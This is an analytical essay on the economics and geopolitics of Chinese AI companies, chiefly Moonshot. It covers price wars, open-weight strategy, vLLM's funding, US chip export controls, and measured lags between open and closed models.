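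Prices give the pessimists some support. Ermao argues that competition is reducing the income companies can earn from intelligence alone. Anthropic charged developers $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the same for the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. This suggests that Anthropic couldn't easily charge more for a better model. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's profit per token fell, because its own costs may have fallen.

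Chinese prices are far lower. In April 2025 Baidu cut the input price of one model to 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million tokens, less than a twentieth of Anthropic's price. Ermao cites executives at several cloud companies who told the magazine *Caijing* that gross margins on running models in China were above 60% before May 2024, and that a round of price cuts that month pushed them below zero. At a 60% margin, a service that sells for 100 yuan costs 40 yuan to provide, so the seller loses money if it cuts the price by more than 60% without also lowering its costs.

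The price war supports Zhu's doubts about model companies and helps the applications he prefers by making their main input cheaper. It is also why OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot now charge separately for tools such as web search. The model companies are moving into applications, which makes them dangerous to Cursor.

### Yang's change of course on open models

In 2024 Yang firmly favoured closed models. Just after Google released its open model Gemma, Zhang asked him whether application companies could rely on open models. He said that open models were behind closed ones and that the gap didn't look temporary.

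Traditional open-source software improves because anyone can contribute to it. Yang thought this no longer worked for AI, because a few organisations still do the development and outsiders often lack the compute to test their ideas. He argued that closed companies would attract the talent and the capital. He thought opening a leading model would most likely be unreasonable, and that the companies that did open their models would be laggards, or would be giving away small models of little value to disrupt the market. He also told Overseas Unicorn that the open image model Stable Diffusion was in an awkward position, because its users were so dispersed that it could improve only through a better base model.

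Moonshot then released K2 as an open-weight model in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026. K3 was a large and valuable model. Platformer's *China has a new top model* called it "very good" but warned that the hype might be getting ahead of reality.

Moonshot's position suggests a few plausible reasons for the change, though Yang may have had others. One is that opening its models was consistent with his 2024 argument, which implied that a company in second place has less to lose by doing so. Moonshot led in China but still trailed the best American models. DeepSeek had also shown that an open Chinese model could win millions of users and worldwide attention. And a company that charges for searches and for running agents can give away the weights and still have something to sell.

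Part of Yang's 2024 argument now looks wrong. He expected capital to gather around closed companies, but investors quadrupled Moonshot's valuation after it had opened K2. He was closer to right about who does the work, since Moonshot doesn't rely on volunteers but trains its models with its own staff and money, then publishes them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has by contrast shown some regret about keeping ChatGPT closed, saying that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history". Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) endorses that remark and recommends that Western developers "go all-in" on open models with low operating costs if they want more users abroad. Opening models is a good way to gain users, but it makes earning money harder because anyone with enough chips can offer the same model at a lower price. Chatham House partly acknowledges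 this problem, as it also wants American companies to find many more applications that bring in revenue, which is close to what Zhu was asking for in 2024.

Open models also weaken Yao's case a little. A company in Cursor's position could start from open weights and train them further on its own data, which would cost much less than training a model from scratch. Its supplier couldn't later withdraw the model or raise the price. But the model might still be worse than the best closed ones.

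### Who maintains the software underneath

Most companies can do little with a model's weights unless they have software that runs them cheaply. vLLM is one of the main free programs for this, and its developer You Kaichao spoke to Zhang for three hours in the episode of 28 July 2026.

StationLM's list of topics includes PagedAttention, the method vLLM is best known for. A model keeps a working memory of each conversation while it writes. Older systems reserved one long block of chip memory for the longest possible reply, so a 200-token answer in a space for 2,000 left 90% of that space unused. PagedAttention allocates memory in small blocks as the reply grows, so the same chip can serve more people at once. Continuous batching, another topic on the list, also saves money by starting a new request as soon as an old one finishes. Prices in China are so low that savings like these can decide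 whether a company makes a profit on each request.

Every company running vLLM gets these savings, whether or not it helps maintain the program. The topics suggest two ways of dealing with this problem. One is to design models and infrastructure together, which gives model makers a reason to contribute engineers, since a new model is worth more to them if it runs well on widely used software from the first day. The other is to form a start-up and raise money from investors, which appears in the list alongside the governance of the project and its community.

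Investors could pay for full-time work that volunteers might never finish, but they will eventually want a return. Companies usually earn one by selling hosting, support or extra features for the free program. That gives them a reason to keep the best improvements for paying customers, and outside contributors may then stop working for free. The episode's title quotes the line "If vLLM fails, we'll regret it for the rest of our lives", which expresses strong commitment to the project but leaves open who should pay for it.

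## Limited computing power and the gap with the United States

In February 2024, when Sora was out and Chinese companies had not yet matched GPT-4, Zhang told Yang Zhilin that the gap between China and the United States seemed to be widening and asked whether he felt anxious. She raised the subject with Yao Shunyu of Google DeepMind by asking whether another Yao Shunyu, at Tencent, kept trying to recruit him and why he didn't go.

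"The gap" can refer to how well the models perform, how many chips each country has, who invents new methods, where the best researchers work, or how much the companies earn, and its size can vary greatly depending on which is meant. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were a few months behind the best public American ones, but the difference in chips was closer to two years' growth.

### Yang's answers in 2024

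Yang called the lag an objective fact but thought the real gap might be shrinking. He agreed with Zhang's explanation that the technology improves steeply at first and then levels off. That would let followers close in on the leader as its progress slows.

He expected some gap to last, but thought the top Chinese companies might lead in certain areas within two or three years, once they had built up their infrastructure, talent and culture. His forecast was about right. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that Kimi K3 beat the top American models on some benchmarks in July 2026, including a ranking for front-end coding.

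He said only that Moonshot should match GPT-4 soon. He thought everyone would get there eventually, and that a lead starts to matter at around six months. He was talking about Chinese rivals, but the six-month threshold is also useful for judging the gap with the United States.

Yang's forecast about chips was worse. He told Zhang that prices had once changed daily, with a machine going from 260 to 340 overnight and then back down (he gave no unit). He blamed geopolitics, uneven production and market sentiment. But he said supply had improved, partly because companies that no longer wanted to train models were selling their chips, and he didn't expect a major bottleneck for at least one to two years. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said early in 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to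 simply scale up compute". Yang may have been right that Moonshot could get the chips it needed for its 2024 models, but it couldn't get as many as it wanted.

### Research, talent and organisation

Li Guangmi sees Chinese companies as weak in basic research and strong in application. In 2024, Zhang quoted him to Yang as saying that Chinese model companies didn't yet have very recognisable technology of their own. Yang replied that they had spent 2023 getting the basics running. In January 2026, Li closed a panel he was moderating at the AGI-Next summit by asking for more compute for young researchers and three to five years of patience, according to the transcript published as Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He hoped this might produce a Chinese equivalent of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

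Zhu Xiaohu counts open models and data centres among China's advantages. He has a strong case on open models, since the best Chinese one was about three months ahead of the best American one in December 2026. The advantage in data centres is more mixed. Tencent's Yao Shunyu told the AGI-Next audience that China has strong advantages in electricity and infrastructure but lacks a mature software ecosystem and chip production capacity, especially the lithography machines that print circuits. So China can probably build and power data centres faster than it can equip them with good chips.

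The DeepMind Yao answered Zhang about talent from his own experience. In Sozai's transcript, he says that when he left Anthropic, he mainly wanted to learn something different and cared less about leading a project. He did not complain about Chinese laboratories. His namesake joined a Chinese company, so the two careers are poor evidence of which way talent is flowing.

He thinks Anthropic can direct its work from the top in a way that OpenAI can't and that Google's Gemini team finds difficult. Yang similarly complained in 2024 that Google lacked top-down planning. If they're right, this organisational gap also exists between American companies, and a Chinese company could close it without buying any chips.

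### What a shortage of chips does

US export controls bar Chinese developers from the most advanced AI processors. They also restrict chipmaking equipment, which slows China's efforts to produce its own chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a sevenfold difference. They also report that the amount of new capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes a little over two years.

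At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, guessed that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. Epoch AI's figure is probably a better estimate for the two countries as a whole, because it comes from tracking chips. The gap between individual companies could still be larger.

A company with few chips can run fewer experiments. According to ChinaTalk, Lin's team tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it didn't have enough compute to run every experiment on one with 7 billion. With the same training data, the small model needs about a quarter of the compute, so the team can run roughly four times as many experiments. But some problems don't show up in small models, as Moonshot found when it trained K2.

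The final training run also has to be smaller or slower. In 2024 Yang told Overseas Unicorn that he was confident of reaching 10²⁶ operations, then the top of the range for the best models, within a year. If an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of the time, achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 30,000 would finish a run of that size in about 96 days, while 3,000 would need more than two and a half years.

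Training K2, which came out 17 months after that interview, took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of Yang's target. The estimate uses Moonshot's figures of 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, and assumes about six operations per active parameter per token. Moonshot may have trained a larger model without releasing it, but K2 was strong despite the smaller run, which is good evidence for the efficiency argument.

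Reinforcement learning needs chips too. Yang predicted that by 2026 companies might spend ten times as much on having models generate data as on training with it. He also thought the data generation could be spread over many sites. That would help a company whose chips are scattered, though the company would still need a lot of chips.

Finally, serving customers uses chips that researchers also need, so a popular model can slow down work on its successor. Lin said that meeting delivery commitments uses up the vast majority of his side's compute, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research.

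### The K3 pause and the revenue gap

Moonshot did pause new subscriptions after it launched K3 on 16 July 2026. On 19 July, the company announced that 48 hours of demand had pushed it close to its capacity limits. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. The Global Times reporters Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*, specify that the pause covered new consumer subscriptions.

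It's less clear how much export controls contributed to the pause. Moonshot attributed it to unexpectedly high demand, and Shen mentions the controls as part of the wider shortage in China. AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) quotes Lian Jyesu, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who said Moonshot didn't have enough chips for the surge but that the main reason was more likely a failure to anticipate it. An American company could make the same mistake, but would probably find it easier to get more chips afterwards.

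K3's size made the shortage of computing power worse. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and answering users takes additional memory. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the top American models.

Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Publishing weights is one way to get around a shortage of computing capacity, because other companies can then serve the model on their own chips.

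Moonshot's low prices add to the problem. According to Gordon, K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $50. Moonshot would have to sell more than three times as many output tokens to earn the same amount, and it needs chips to produce them. In May 2026 it raised $2 billion, about ten times its annual recurring revenue, which its financial adviser put at more than $200 million.

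Demand in China doesn't help much either, and better chips wouldn't change that. Tencent's Yao thinks American businesses are more willing than Chinese ones to pay for software, and Lin said the enormous use of AI for coding he had heard about from American companies hadn't yet appeared in China.

### What efficiency can replace

The usual reply is that scarcity makes Chinese companies more efficient. Yutong Zhang said the shortage had forced Moonshot to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency. Lin contrasted "rich-people innovation" with "poor-people innovation", arguing that rich laboratories can waste chips, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and infrastructure to work closely together.

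Moonshot has results to show for this. Yang says the Muon optimiser doubles the value of training data. K3 uses a new way of connecting a model's layers, which matched the standard design with 20% less training compute in Moonshot's experiments. At AGI-Next, Yang also presented an architecture called Kimi Linear, which he said runs 6 to 10 times faster than the usual design and does better on long tasks. Such a speedup helps a company serve more customers with the same chips.

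But efficiency gains multiply the compute a company already has, and rivals can copy them. If the two training gains combine fully, they are equivalent to having about 2.5 times as much compute. A company with 10 units would then do the work of 25, still well short of a competitor with 70. If the competitor adopts the same methods, it has the equivalent of 175, and the gap is sevenfold again.

Efficiency is most useful when a company knows what it is trying to build. Tencent's Yao said that Chinese teams can work out a proven method like pre-training within months, but are reluctant to explore long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows what will work. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* similarly describes the model as the result of scaling up known areas such as data, algorithms and tools with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of the computing power that rich laboratories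 "waste" goes on failed attempts to find the next method, and a company can't know in advance which attempts will fail.

Some of the apparent efficiency may also depend on American models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and four other Chinese developers of "illicit" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If the accusation is true, distillation saved these developers money, but it can't put them in the lead because it requires a stronger model to copy.

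Lin thought a bigger gain might come from designing models and chips together. He told the panel he had missed a chance to do this in 2021, when Alibaba's chip team asked him what model architecture to expect in three years, about the time it takes to develop a chip. He didn't dare commit to an answer. Models still use the Transformer, so he would have been right to predict no fundamental change, and he regrets not pushing harder.

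Li asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Tencent's Yao thought it highly likely, provided China could overcome its hardware problems and find more people willing to bet on new methods. Lin said 20% and considered that optimistic. Lin's estimate seems more consistent with what both men said about compute and research, although neither explained how those obstacles led to his estimate.

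### How far behind the models are

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, gave the gloomiest assessment at AGI-Next. Geopolitechs translates him as saying that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed", while ChinaTalk has him saying that it "might still be widening". Geopolitechs' version is safer to rely on because it makes the weaker claim. He reasoned that people in China feel good about the country's success with open models, but most American models are closed. He had just taken Zhipu public and had little commercial reason to disparage its technology.

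In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) later measured part of this gap by counting the days between the first public closed model to reach a given score on a general index and the release of an open model's weights with that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score it matched. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears, so by 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days. At their own releases, K3 had been 95 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 130 days.

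Others used different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on short cybersecurity problems and on simulated networks that take many steps to attack.

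| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Open models as a group | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on long ones |
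| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The figures are compatible. Raschka's is for a different company's model, released in November after Epoch AI had published its cybersecurity result. A general index also averages over many skills, so a company can do well on it while remaining weak at hacking. AISI's results suggest that long tasks account for some of the difference, perhaps because one early mistake can ruin the rest of the task. By Yang's six-month standard, the general lag is tolerable, but the cybersecurity lag matters.

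All of these compare open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The leading open models are Chinese, but a Chinese company could have a better model that it keeps closed. Raschka also dates each open model from the release of its weights. Moonshot was already selling access to K3 before then, so the company's own lag was probably a little shorter than 95 days.

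Unreleased American models are the larger complication, and they support Tang's argument. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company had a model ready three months before releasing it, a public lag of three months would really be six months. Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, was reportedly the best in existence at cybersecurity, but Anthropic limited it to a small number of companies, so a comparison with publicly available models would leave it out.

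Government policy can also change the measured gap without changing what either side can build, because each week an American model is held back for approval makes Chinese models look a week closer. In 2026 the US government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable and told OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.
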